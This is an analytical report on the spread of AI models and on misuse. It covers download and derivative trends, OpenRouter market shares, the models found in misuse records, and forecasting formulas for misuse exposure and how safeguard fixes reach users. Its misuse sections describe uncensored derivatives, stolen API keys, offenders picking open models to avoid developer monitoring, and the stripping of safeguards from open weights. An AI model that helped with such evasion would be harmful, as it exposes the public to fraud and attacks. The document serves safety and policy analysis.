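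A half-life is easier to estimate for derivatives. The share of new derivatives built on Meta's models fell from 44% in August 2024 to about 10% in May 2025, halving roughly every four months. It then stayed near 10% until March 2026. Most developers apparently moved on quickly, while a minority kept building on Llama. Almost a third of Llama's total downloads by March 2026 came in the six months after Qwen overtook it, even though Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes 2025 as "the end of Llama".

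Whether Llama still leads therefore depends on the measure.

| Measure | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, 2026 to August | 227 million (all Meta models) | 2,045 million |
| All derivatives, August 2026 | about 32,000 | 151,448 |
| Exposed Ollama computers, mostly 2025 | First | Second |
| AI papers naming the model, July and August 2026 | 1.92% | 1.30% |

The last row comes from Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model*, which searched the titles and abstracts of 277,735 papers. Researchers have a good reason to keep using an old model, because it lets them compare their results with earlier ones. A paper may also mention Llama without using it.

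### Whether popularity attracts more popularity

If path dependence is strong, a popular base model should attract more derivatives than its quality alone would. Bhandari, Chen and Gao, in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on Hugging Face*, borrow a forecasting method from research on scientific citations that includes such an effect. In the original version, a paper gains citations at a rate proportional to

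η · c · A(t),

where η is the paper's own appeal, c is the number of citations it already has, and A(t) describes how interest fades with age. For a model, derivatives take the place of citations. A base with twice as many derivatives would gain new ones twice as fast, until age caught up with it. Growth would then be slow at first, fast in the middle and slow at the end. Laufer and colleagues found this S-shaped pattern in the ten largest family trees. But a model that people discover gradually and later abandon for a better one would produce the same curve without any popularity effect.

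Qwen's recent growth is a better test of whether popularity attracts more derivatives. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face as saying that Qwen gained about 180 to 210 derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, the total grew by more than a third. A strong popularity effect should have raised the daily number noticeably, but it stayed about the same. The ageing of existing Qwen models may have cancelled the effect, though Alibaba released new ones during those months.

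Quality might explain much of Qwen's lead over Llama. Qwen had 69% of new derivatives and Llama had 11%, which is the split the choice equation predicts if Qwen's answers win 86% of blind votes against Llama's. That margin would be huge for models of the same age, but by February 2026 developers were mostly comparing new Qwen models with Llama models from 2024. Qwen also offered many more models, which would raise its total share even if each were only as good as a Llama model.

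People seem to use popularity to choose among obscure models. The start-up Remyx AI found that its older model SpaceQwen kept attracting more downloads than its successor, SpaceThinker, even though SpaceQwen's page pointed to the better model. In *Making Your Weights Great*, Remyx AI attributes this to visible download counts, which it considers more influential than good documentation. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of 66,909 models, found that documentation was the most consistent difference between popular and unpopular models. When given one popular and one unpopular model, a statistical model that relied heavily on documentation length correctly identified the popular one 86% of the time. The two findings are compatible because well-known companies tend to write longer documentation, and their models would be popular anyway.

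New releases show how much a developer's installed base matters. Lambert and Brand compare each model with others of similar size and age:

RAM = downloads after t days / tenth-highest downloads in the size class after t days.

A score above 1 means the model is ahead of that tenth-place mark. OpenAI had published hardly any open-weight language models since 2019, yet its GPT-OSS 120B scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Chinese models led the open-weight capability rankings at the time, so neither an installed base nor leading capability explains its adoption. OpenAI's fame and demand from companies that avoid Chinese models probably do. DeepSeek already had the most downloaded very large model, but its V3.2 scored below 1 at every checkpoint. It later climbed to fourth in its class. MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4.2 after a week to 0.8 after three months, so a strong launch doesn't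 guarantee lasting use.

Popularity could also lead to better models, and so to more popularity, if a developer learns from what others build on its models. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs to the developer. It attributes the rest to this kind of learning, which would give the maker of a free model a reason to subsidise adoption. However, Jamison and Yu chose the cost figures so that the openness seen in practice would make sense for the companies. The estimate therefore assumes that companies such as Meta and Alibaba were right to expect a long-term return, but Llama 4 shows that a large community of developers does not guarantee a successful next model.

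## Which models turn up in records of misuse

Criminals can use the same open-weight models and chatbots as everyone else, but they may choose between them differently. Someone using a stolen account has no reason to care about price, and a fraudster may avoid the best model because its developer monitors for fraud. Weak safeguards may therefore influence their choice, along with capability, price, access and habit.

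### Who keeps the records

AI developers publish the most detailed accounts of misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google look for customers who break their rules, close their accounts and describe some of the cases in threat reports. Each company sees mainly what people do with its own models. In the June edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that it is only one part of the AI world and welcomes the other two companies' reports. The companies also don't publish a random sample of cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes the most notable and novel cases the company found, which Anthropic warns aren't typical.

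Security agencies and police usually start investigating from the victim's side, and they can often work out how an attacker got in without learning which AI model the attacker used. Researchers who study criminal marketplaces can see what sellers advertise, but sellers may lie about their products. Child-protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse and works to get them removed, see finished images, which often carry no reliable sign of the model that made them.

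Misuse of open-weight models is the hardest to detect. Developers can monitor a model's use and ban its users only if they control access, which they give up by publishing the weights, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute. Skilled attackers may choose open models for this reason, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*.

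This difference in visibility can badly distort the totals. Suppose 30% of offenders use closed models and developers catch one in five of them, while investigators identify the model in only one in a hundred cases that involve an open one. Closed models would then make up

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 90%

of the records, three times their true share. The records are therefore much better evidence of what particular offenders did than of which models offenders use most.

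### The models behind criminal chatbots

Criminals have sold their own chatbots since the early days of ChatGPT. According to *Malla* (2024), a study of these services, the seller takes an existing language model, puts a website or an API in front of it and advertises it as a tool for writing phishing emails, scam pages or malicious code. Some sellers used a public API, such as OpenAI's, against its rules. Others used "uncensored" open-weight models, such as Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored and Pygmalion-13B, which their makers had altered to refuse less.

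Both models were derivatives of Meta's Llama models, which hobbyists also liked to build on at the time, and neither was close to the best model available. Capability alone therefore can't explain the sellers' choices. Weak safeguards alone can't explain them either, since some sellers misused OpenAI's API even though they could download uncensored models for free. Sellers apparently differed in how they weighed quality against the risk of losing access to a model.

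Customers of these services choose the seller but often can't choose the model. The seller can replace the model without telling them, just as OpenAI can change the model behind ChatGPT. A criminal chatbot could therefore have loyal customers even if the model behind it changed every few months.

By early 2025, some services claimed to be independent of the big developers. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) mentions Xanthorox, which appeared on darknet forums as a model built for cyberattacks and able to run on private infrastructure. No AI company can close the account of a service like that. However, sellers have a reason to exaggerate how original their model is, and Xanthorox may well be a derivative of a popular one.

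A fraud that Anthropic uncovered in 2026 gives better evidence of what buyers want. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent requests to a different model and stole customers' login details. The group evidently expected the name Claude to attract buyers. If customers kept using the service without noticing the substitution, they valued the name more than any advantage Claude had in their work.

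### Stolen access and cheap open models

Several groups in Anthropic's cases paid nothing for Claude because they had stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer. A French-speaking activist who attacked political parties and media organisations ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took keys from companies they had broken into and used them for further attacks, and one key lasted about three weeks.

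Someone with a stolen key uses whatever model the victim was paying for. If more companies buy Claude, more Claude keys will leak. Theft should therefore make misuse follow a model's popularity among businesses, and particularly how much they spend on it. It should also favour closed models, which received 96% of companies' spending on AI models in the Menlo Ventures figures for 2026. Expensive models are the most attractive to thieves because somebody else pays, whereas a high price usually discourages use.

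Attackers without stolen access can use cheap open-weight models. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks by AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to ready-made software for directing agents, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

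These are the same two sources of supply that *Malla* found almost three years earlier. The NCSC did not say which models attackers used or how many attackers used each source, so its statement supports both price and ease of access as explanations but doesn't rank them. It also suggests that attackers may not need the best model, because none of the weaknesses under attack were new and the tools gave attackers no abilities that a typical criminal lacked. The tools mainly made the work faster, cheaper and more thorough. Buyers of ordinary agent software made a similar choice in 2026, when they moved to cheap models that were good enough.

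Switching costs look low for these attackers. The NCSC named six software frameworks and remarked that tools come and go. Since attackers combine the frameworks with either open models or resold access to closed ones, the model seems replaceable. An attacker who has only downloaded such a framework would also lose little of their own work by switching.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that weak monitoring matters more than price. Developers of closed models keep logs, so attackers who use them risk exposing their methods, goals and targets. In Saxe's view, this risk held many attackers back until GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, became good enough to work on long tasks by itself. The timing of the NCSC's warning fits this argument but doesn't show that attackers switched to avoid monitoring, because legitimate developers with no need to hide were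 moving to open-weight models during the same months. Anthropic's cases also include many attackers whom the logs did not deter, though attackers who stayed away could not appear in those cases.

### Scams and propaganda with everyday tools

Many offenders use chatbots for routine office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and messages. They also used it to analyse accounts, write daily reports and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. Some gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked it for tax advice.

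People who tell ChatGPT that they are scammers probably use it for the same reasons other people do: it is famous, easy to get and good at translation. They clearly did not choose it for its privacy. A better model would not have helped them much. OpenAI found that the success of the scams and propaganda campaigns it studied depended mostly on advertising and on the popularity of the accounts that posted the material. In one campaign, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none.

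The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* draws on more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024. In case after case, the offenders had added AI to their existing methods. They should therefore be able to switch models fairly easily, because the rest of the operation doesn't depend on the model.

Offenders also increasingly used more than one model. A propaganda operation, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write instructions for other companies' video generators. An operator in Bangladesh used Claude to write false news stories and at least 1,500 descriptions of pictures. Claude could not make the pictures, so Anthropic thinks other companies' models probably did. In both cases the models complemented each other, so the offender did not have to choose just one.

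### Deepfakes and the add-ons for Stable Diffusion

Lock-in among abusers is most likely with image generators. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight family of models first released in 2022, generates pictures from written descriptions. Volunteers have made huge numbers of add-ons for it, many of them small files called LoRAs that teach the model a style, an object or a particular person's face. An add-on made for one family generally doesn't work with another, so someone who moves to a newer model loses access to a large collection, much as a Lotus user would have lost their macros. The add-ons also create an indirect network effect.

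Flux, an open-weight family released in 2024, can be compared with the older Stable Diffusion to look for this effect. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, examined variants of both families on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site where people share image models. Variants designed to make sexually explicit images made up 3.7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 4.7% of the Flux variants. In both families, these explicit variants got a lot of use.

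Makers of explicit variants were slightly more common among those who made Flux variants than among those who made Stable Diffusion variants. If they had been locked in to Stable Diffusion, they should have been rarer. So the old add-ons did not keep them from adopting a new model, at least no more than they kept other hobbyists from doing so.

This is weaker evidence about the people who use the variants. Suppose the older family had 100,000 variants and the newer one had 10,000. At the percentages above, the older family would still have 3,700 explicit variants and the newer one 470, so a user might stay with the older family for the wider choice. One maker can also supply thousands of users, so Flux's percentage could rise because of a few makers who adopted it early, while most users remained with Stable Diffusion. And many explicit variants don't imitate a real person, so the two percentages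 measure interest in sexual images better than they measure abuse.

The study also counted variants that imitate real people, most of them women, and found almost 800 on Civitai and 11 on Hugging Face. This difference is much bigger than the one between the two model families, which suggests that access matters a great deal, since makers upload where the site allows it and where they expect to find users. A site that allows these variants and has users for them can have a network effect of its own, whichever model its members prefer.

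Continued use of Stable Diffusion for abuse would not by itself prove lock-in. Anyone who downloaded it years ago can still run it, and it may be good enough for them or the only model their computer can run. A better test would track monthly downloads of abusive and ordinary variants after Flux came out. If add-ons keep abusers on Stable Diffusion more than they keep other users, downloads of abusive variants should have shifted to Flux more slowly than downloads of ordinary ones.

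### What state-linked groups used

Governments can afford any model on sale and have staff who could run an open one, so price and skill should limit them less than they do ordinary criminals. The table lists some of the groups that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2026.

| Group | Closed model | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Claude, for most stages of its attacks | None reported |
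| Chinese police influence operations | ChatGPT, for planning and editing reports | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers |
| Chinese military researcher | Claude, for targeting software | A model on an internal network |
| Consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Claude, for building a surveillance system | A local model, for running it |

Three of the four used a closed American model together with one they could run themselves. The case from Mali shows most clearly why. The consultant used Claude to design and write the system, a difficult job done once, and a local model to produce reports on people for as long as the system runs. Anthropic's closure of the account stopped the development work but not the surveillance. Capability seems to have mattered for building the system, and control over access for running it.

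The Chinese case rests on one user's claim to ChatGPT that police teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this. Both models are popular with ordinary users. If the claim is true, the police chose much as other Chinese organisations would, from well-known models they could legally run in China.

Several Chinese groups took extra trouble to use American models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in mainland China, yet Anthropic found a local state security office producing daily briefings with Claude. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two operations that used ChatGPT to write posts criticising American technology policy, including the building of AI data centres. OpenAI says it can't tell why the operations didn't use Chinese models. Better English may be one reason.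 Neither price nor ease of access explains such a choice, which leaves quality, habit and reputation. These cases don't show that such groups generally prefer American models, because the American companies can't see the groups that use only Chinese ones.

State-linked groups also build up instructions that can make it harder to switch models. The Russian espionage group ran much of its work through instruction files known as skills. The Chinese security office wrote an internal manual on using AI, with a ready-made prompt for Claude. Such instructions often work less well on another model, so switching might significantly set back a group with a large collection, though nobody has measured this effect for these groups.

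### What offenders did when they lost access

When a developer closes an offender's account, the offender has to decide what to do next, as legitimate customers do when a developer retires a model. Some go back to the same developer. The operation that used other companies' video generators, which was probably Russian, had already lost its ChatGPT accounts once before OpenAI caught it using ChatGPT again. The Bangladeshi operator used 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects that person to try to open more. Opening another account lets offenders keep using the same prompts and habits, so it should usually be the easiest choice.

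Some offenders have been caught at more than one company. OpenAI disrupted an influence operation in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic exposed another by the same people. In 2026 OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after a ban, and Anthropic then found a Kenyan propagandist on Claude. These offenders may have switched models or used both companies' models all along, and the companies' reports don't give the dates needed to tell which.

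A refusal can also lead someone to use another tool for the refused task and keep the original for other work. In October 2025 the Chinese police user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

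Kim could count how many programmers changed developers when a model was retired. No comparable figure exists for offenders, because a developer can't see where the people it bans go next. The known cases show that some return and some appear elsewhere, but not how often either happens.

It is even harder to tell whether offenders move when a stronger model comes out. Anthropic found people misusing its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which range from small and cheap to large and expensive, but found only one case involving the stronger Fable and Mythos models. This is only weak evidence against capability as the main reason offenders choose a model, because Anthropic had given Fable and Mythos stricter safeguards against cyberattacks, and Mythos was not generally available for at least part of the period. Offenders may have wanted the strongest models and been unable to get or use them.

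In 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously targeted hotel-booking and payment companies attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed. The group was clearly not content with whatever it already had, although an unreleased model might also have been valuable to sell.

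### Common misuse and severe misuse

Forecasts should probably treat common and severe misuse separately. Scams, spam and simple propaganda need only an adequate model, so the people behind them should mostly use whichever models are popular. A rare attack that could do exceptional damage may need abilities that few models have, so attackers should choose a model for its capability.

The records give moderate support to the idea that people who misuse models choose the same popular ones as everyone else. The scammers and propagandists used ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, and few of them seem to have looked for an obscure model with the weakest possible safeguards. But misuse of popular models is also the easiest to notice, either because their developers look for it or because people recognise the names. Someone who runs an uncensored derivative at home would not appear in the records.

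Support for the second half is weaker. Anthropic's most serious cases involved capable models, but Claude was also one of the most popular choices for business and programming, so capability and popularity would both predict this pattern. Lone activists, criminal groups and intelligence services all used models from the same three Claude families. Anthropic also stresses that the degree of autonomy a group gives AI is a poor guide to the harm. A person directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

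The single exception involving Fable or Mythos was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers without permission. The quality of the copy depends on the quality of the original, so someone doing this has more reason than a scammer to use the best model. One case is very little evidence, but it is what one would expect if offenders seek out the strongest models when a weaker one would defeat the purpose.

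The best data on differences in severity come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). Guru, Moix and Klein, who all work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account got a score from 0 to 100 based on the user's intentions and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential damage. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 67% used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move through a victim's network after breaking in. Those 54 scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

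Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), so differences in skill accounted for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the differences in risk. The most dangerous users were therefore not simply the experts, who might have been the likeliest to compare models carefully. The researchers did not break the results down by model, so they can't show whether the riskiest users chose stronger versions of Claude.

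The results also suggest that common misuse can become more severe over time. The share of accounts posing a medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and Anthropic released stronger models during that time. If better models caused the increase, people who had chosen Claude for ordinary reasons became more dangerous without switching away from it, and a popular model can enable severe misuse by people who never sought a more capable one. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which may have favoured the more active offenders.

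## How to forecast spread, misuse and the reach of safeguards

Forecasting each model's share is a stricter test of past use, capability and price as predictors than explaining the shares afterwards. An analyst who already knows which model spread most can find a plausible explanation for almost any result.

### A fair test

Suppose that on 1 March a forecaster predicts each model's share of tokens three, six and twelve months later, using only information available that day. Four methods could compete:

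- Past share assumes that every model keeps the share it has now.
- Capability gives larger shares to models with higher test scores.
- Price-adjusted capability does the same after marking down expensive models.
- A combined forecast uses past share, capability and price together.

Every method except past share needs weights, such as how much extra share a higher test score brings. The forecaster should estimate these weights from earlier months and then keep them fixed. A single starting date could favour one method by luck, so the forecaster should repeat the comparison from many dates.

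A simple way to score a forecast is to add up the absolute differences between forecast and actual market shares, then halve the total. The result is the percentage of the market that the forecast assigned to the wrong models. If a forecast gives Claude 70% and Gemini 30%, and each ends up with 50%, the error is 20%.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* provides usable weights for OpenRouter. Between February 2024 and May 2026, an extra standard deviation of capability multiplied a model's share by about 15, other things being equal. Cutting the price to a tenth multiplied it by about 5. Price-adjusted capability is therefore roughly

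k − 0.25·ln(p),

where k is capability in standard deviations and p is the price. A model that costs a tenth as much can be 0.58 standard deviations weaker and still do as well. Price may matter more than this, because expensive models may have advantages that tests miss.

The paper also has a way to combine these factors with past share:

ln(share this week) = ρ·ln(share last week) + (1 − ρ)·ln(share on merit).

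"Share on merit" is the share a model would get if every customer chose afresh, and ρ is the fraction of customers who don't reconsider their choice in a given week. Even when ρ is high, the starting share soon loses its predictive value. If ρ were 0.9, the starting share would have a weight of 25% after three months and less than 1% after a year.

New releases are a bigger problem for forecasts of individual versions. According to the same paper, a frontier version's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period and falls to about 4% after a year. A twelve-month forecast therefore has to assign most of the market to models that don't exist yet.

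### The closest published test

Nobody seems to have published a contest between all four methods. The nearest thing is a test in *The Economic Depreciation* of how fast versions lose share in twelve kinds of use, from programming to trivia. The predicted weekly loss is

θ·(1 − s)·g / 52,

where θ is how strongly customers respond to capability, s is the version's own share, and g is how much the models in that use improve in a year. In programming, θ was 3.03 and g was 1.04, which gives a loss of about 6% a week. The actual loss was about 8%.

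The researchers estimated θ from records up to May 2025, then used it to predict the decline of versions released later. On average, the actual declines were 1.03 times the predicted ones, with an error range of 0.63 to 1.38. Translation was the clear failure, as the formula predicted a loss of about 3% a week but the versions lost nothing.

This is good evidence that capability helps predict how quickly a version fades, but weaker evidence about which model will replace it. The formula also uses the rate at which models actually improved, which a forecaster would have to guess.

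### A small comparison

OpenRouter's published figures allow a rough comparison of the predictors over eleven months. The table shows its token shares from about the start of December 2025 alongside its request shares for the week of 2 November 2026.

| Developer | December 2025 (tokens) | November 2026 (requests) |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 28.6% | about 2% |
| Google | 19.6% | 13.6% |
| Anthropic | 13.2% | 5.8% |
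| OpenAI | 9.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Test models from unnamed developers | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek | 5.4% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax | 3.3% | about 2% |
| Z.ai | 2.3% | 7.4% |
| All others | 7.0% | about 10% |

By November, xAI and MiniMax were no longer among the nine largest names, so each had at most 2.3%. The calculation uses an assumed 2% for each.

A forecast of unchanged shares underestimated DeepSeek by 26.4 points, OpenAI by 9.8, Z.ai by 5.1 and the "others" row by 2.8. These shortfalls add up to an error of about 44%. Giving each of the ten rows 10% would have reduced the error to 35%.

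The crudest forecast based on capability did even worse. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest-scoring models in early December 2025. Giving each of them a third of the market would have misallocated 61% of it, the share that went to other developers.

The result is similar using tokens alone, which avoids the awkward comparison of tokens with requests. OpenRouter puts the open-weight share of tokens at 31% in the first week of December 2025 and 73% in the week of 9 November 2026. The no-change forecast was therefore wrong about at least 42% of tokens, and the capability forecast about at least 73%.

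Price-adjusted capability is harder to assess as a predictor because it needs a price and a test score for every model on sale. It would probably have favoured DeepSeek, whose V3.2 cost a small fraction of the price of the leading models. But it would also have favoured xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which was similarly cheap, and xAI then lost most of its share. A single pair of dates can't test a combined forecast because it leaves no earlier data to set the weights.

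At least for developers, it is easier to forecast who will be among the leaders than what share each will have. The next table uses the ten most used versions in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* from around January 2026 and OpenRouter's lists from late February and early November.

| From | To | Versions still in the top ten | Developers still in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Late February | 4 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
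| Late February | Early November | 0 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| January | Early November | 0 of 10 | 3 of 6 |

The top ten versions in January did not help predict the top ten in November, but half of their developers were still in the top ten. Similarly, *The Economic Depreciation* found that a version loses 96% of its value in a year, while the capability a developer carries into its next versions loses only 39% to 50%.

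Even a developer's market share can rise and fall within months. Xiaomi was too small to be listed separately in December 2025. By 1 April it had 22.3% of the market, according to Digital Applied's *OpenRouter Rankings April 2026* (2026), but in November it was again too small to be listed. A forecast based on Xiaomi's April share would have been about as wrong as one based on xAI's December share.

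All of this concerns a marketplace where switching is easy. Past share should predict adoption better for consumer chatbots, but it can still mislead. Constantin (2026), in *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, reports that AI search had been "basically one product", ChatGPT, a year earlier and had since split among several. ChatGPT still had the most users, so a forecast based on past share would have been right about the leader but would have overstated its lead.

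### How earlier forecasts fared

The worst forecast in this field may be one for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025. Bhandari and colleagues used 20 days of downloads to predict that it would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. More than a year later, Lambert and Brand counted only 1.15 billion for all the prominent Chinese models together.

The citation formula behind this prediction has three adjustable numbers for each model: how soon interest peaks, how long it lasts and how appealing the model is. With so few days of data, many curves can fit the start and then diverge widely. The researchers' fits to derivative counts had a related problem, since the estimated appeal was around 1 or less for most models but reached ten million for a few. A curve can fit past data well and still be useless for prediction, so a fair test needs data the forecaster has not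 used.

Capability forecasts have been more accurate than the market-share forecasts above. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on past results from 38 models, then predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the beginning of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% that February, only about six points below the forecast made a year earlier. The researchers had worried that their method was too cautious, but it was slightly too optimistic.

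In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown predicted that dangerous capabilities would appear first at a few big developers and spread later. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, a given level of capability costs less to reach, so more organisations can afford to train a model that good (the access effect). The richest developers can use the same improvements to train something better (the performance effect).

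The theory has held up well so far. The strongest models still come from companies with huge computing budgets, and others catch up within months. But the theory is about who can train a model, and most people use models that somebody else trained. The paper does treat published weights as a separate route for diffusion, and that route was very important in 2026.

Aubakirova and colleagues described a split in which closed models got the high-value work and open-weight models got cheap, high-volume tasks. This predicted well how OpenRouter's tokens and spending divided in 2026. Their remark that price alone explained little about usage predicted less well once agents made token prices matter much more.

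### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between closed and open-weight models matters for misuse because it indicates how long a developer's monitoring can restrict access to a new capability. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, while an earlier estimate was three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag in hacking and other cyber skills, where the best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

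Other estimates are similar. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the cyber gap at four to seven months. FutureSearch cites a US government evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, partly because the evaluation used less public tests, and developers can't easily prepare a model for questions they haven't seen.

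Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones also depend on the method. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a model from only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4 months describe a gap that had already closed, and nobody yet knew how long open models would take to reach 60. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score has often had some luck, which may favor closed models because testers usually run more of them.

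Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) shows the danger of extending a trend. The company, which sells software for running AI models, drew a straight line through the shrinking gap between open and closed models on one index, and the line reached zero on 3 December. The post was partly a joke, and it also checked 18 other measures. The date has passed, and closed models are still ahead.

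The open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens more than doubled while Epoch's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones rose from three months to four, so watching for a shrinking lag would not have predicted this growth. The difference was that open-weight models had become good enough for agents, even though the best closed models stayed ahead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed models will keep an advantage with people who constantly bring new kinds of problems, because of qualities that tests don't capture well. This may limit how far open-weight models spread. The article also predicts that Chinese developers of open-weight models will have trouble raising money, with effects on capability three to nine months later, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

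### From spread to misuse

A model's popularity is only part of its contribution to misuse. A simple estimate of total exposure is

E = Σ sᵢ·hᵢ·fᵢ,

where, for each model i, s is the share of would-be offenders who use it, h is the harm it enables beyond what they could do without it, and f is the chance that its safeguards fail. The sum runs over all models.

The numbers in this example are invented. "Strong" is the most capable model and "Popular" is weaker but much more widely used. The remaining 35% of offenders use other models, which the example leaves out.

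| Hypothetical model | Share of offenders (s) | Harm enabled (h) | Chance that safeguards fail (f) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5% | 20 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Popular | 60% | 2 | 25% | 0.30 |

The Popular model contributes three times as much exposure as the Strong model, even though Strong enables ten times as much harm per offender. A forecaster who looked only at capability would wrongly prioritize monitoring Strong.

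If Strong can help with a rare kind of attack that raises the harm it enables from 20 to 100, its exposure becomes 0.05 × 100 × 0.10 = 0.50, more than Popular's 0.30. Strong's exposure exceeds Popular's once the harm passes 60. It would also do so if the harm stayed at 20 but someone found a trick that defeated Strong's safeguards more than 30% of the time.

The formula also shows why common and severe misuse need separate forecasts. For scams and spam, h varies little between models, so the estimate should depend mostly on popularity. For attacks that only the best models make possible, h is close to zero for all other models. The records of misuse are too skewed to provide good estimates of s for either kind.

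The lag matters mainly through its effect on f, the chance that safeguards fail. When an open-weight model reaches Strong's level, offenders can remove its safeguards, so f may rise from 10% to nearly 100%. With the original figures, the same 5% of offenders would then create an exposure of 1.00 instead of 0.10. If Epoch's estimate of the lag for cyber skills is right, defenders would have six or seven months to prepare.

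The formula can mislead if it treats the three factors as independent. Suppose Popular's developer improves its safeguards so that they fail only 5% of the time. If nobody leaves, exposure falls from 0.30 to 0.06. But some offenders may move to an unprotected open-weight model that enables a harm of 1.5. If half of them do, the total becomes

(0.30 × 2 × 0.05) + (0.30 × 1.5 × 1.00) = 0.48,

which is worse than before. In this example the safeguard reduces total exposure only if fewer than about 29% of Popular's offenders move. A safeguard's value therefore depends partly on offenders' switching costs, and the frequent use of several models in known cases suggests that those costs are often low. But offenders who give up, or who waste weeks on a worse model, also count in the safeguard's favour.

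### Whose safeguards cover most use

The share of use that a developer's safeguards cover depends on whether use is measured in requests or tokens. In the week of 2 November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 38.7% of OpenRouter's requests. A week later, all closed models together processed 27% of its tokens. The three companies' safeguards could therefore do less to prevent automated hacking, which uses many tokens, than to prevent chatbots from giving dangerous advice.

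Rules that applied only to American developers would miss much of the traffic on OpenRouter. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion of the platform's 127 trillion tokens in the week of 7 September, and American models 21.8 trillion. But OpenRouter is an American company, and other American companies host Chinese open-weight models, so rules for American companies that sell access to models could cover some of this traffic.

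DeepSeek's 31.8% share of requests also overstates its control. When it trains a model to refuse certain requests, each copy of the model keeps those refusals until somebody removes them, but DeepSeek's bans on users don't apply to copies that others run.

### How a fix reaches users

How quickly a fix spreads depends on where the developer puts it. A filter that checks requests to a closed model can protect users of every version on the day the developer switches it on. A fix made by training a new version protects only users who switch to that version. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't change the copies people already have.

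DeepSeek's users show how long the middle stage can last. In OpenRouter's 10,000-token group, which covers fairly short requests, the Flash versions from April, July, September and October were all in heavy use in early November. The October version received 252 million requests in a week, only 29% of the four versions' total, while the April version received 210 million. Measured in tokens, the October version had three times the traffic of the September version, so the heaviest users had switched much faster than everyone else. A safety team that tracked only tokens would greatly overestimate how many users its fix had reached.

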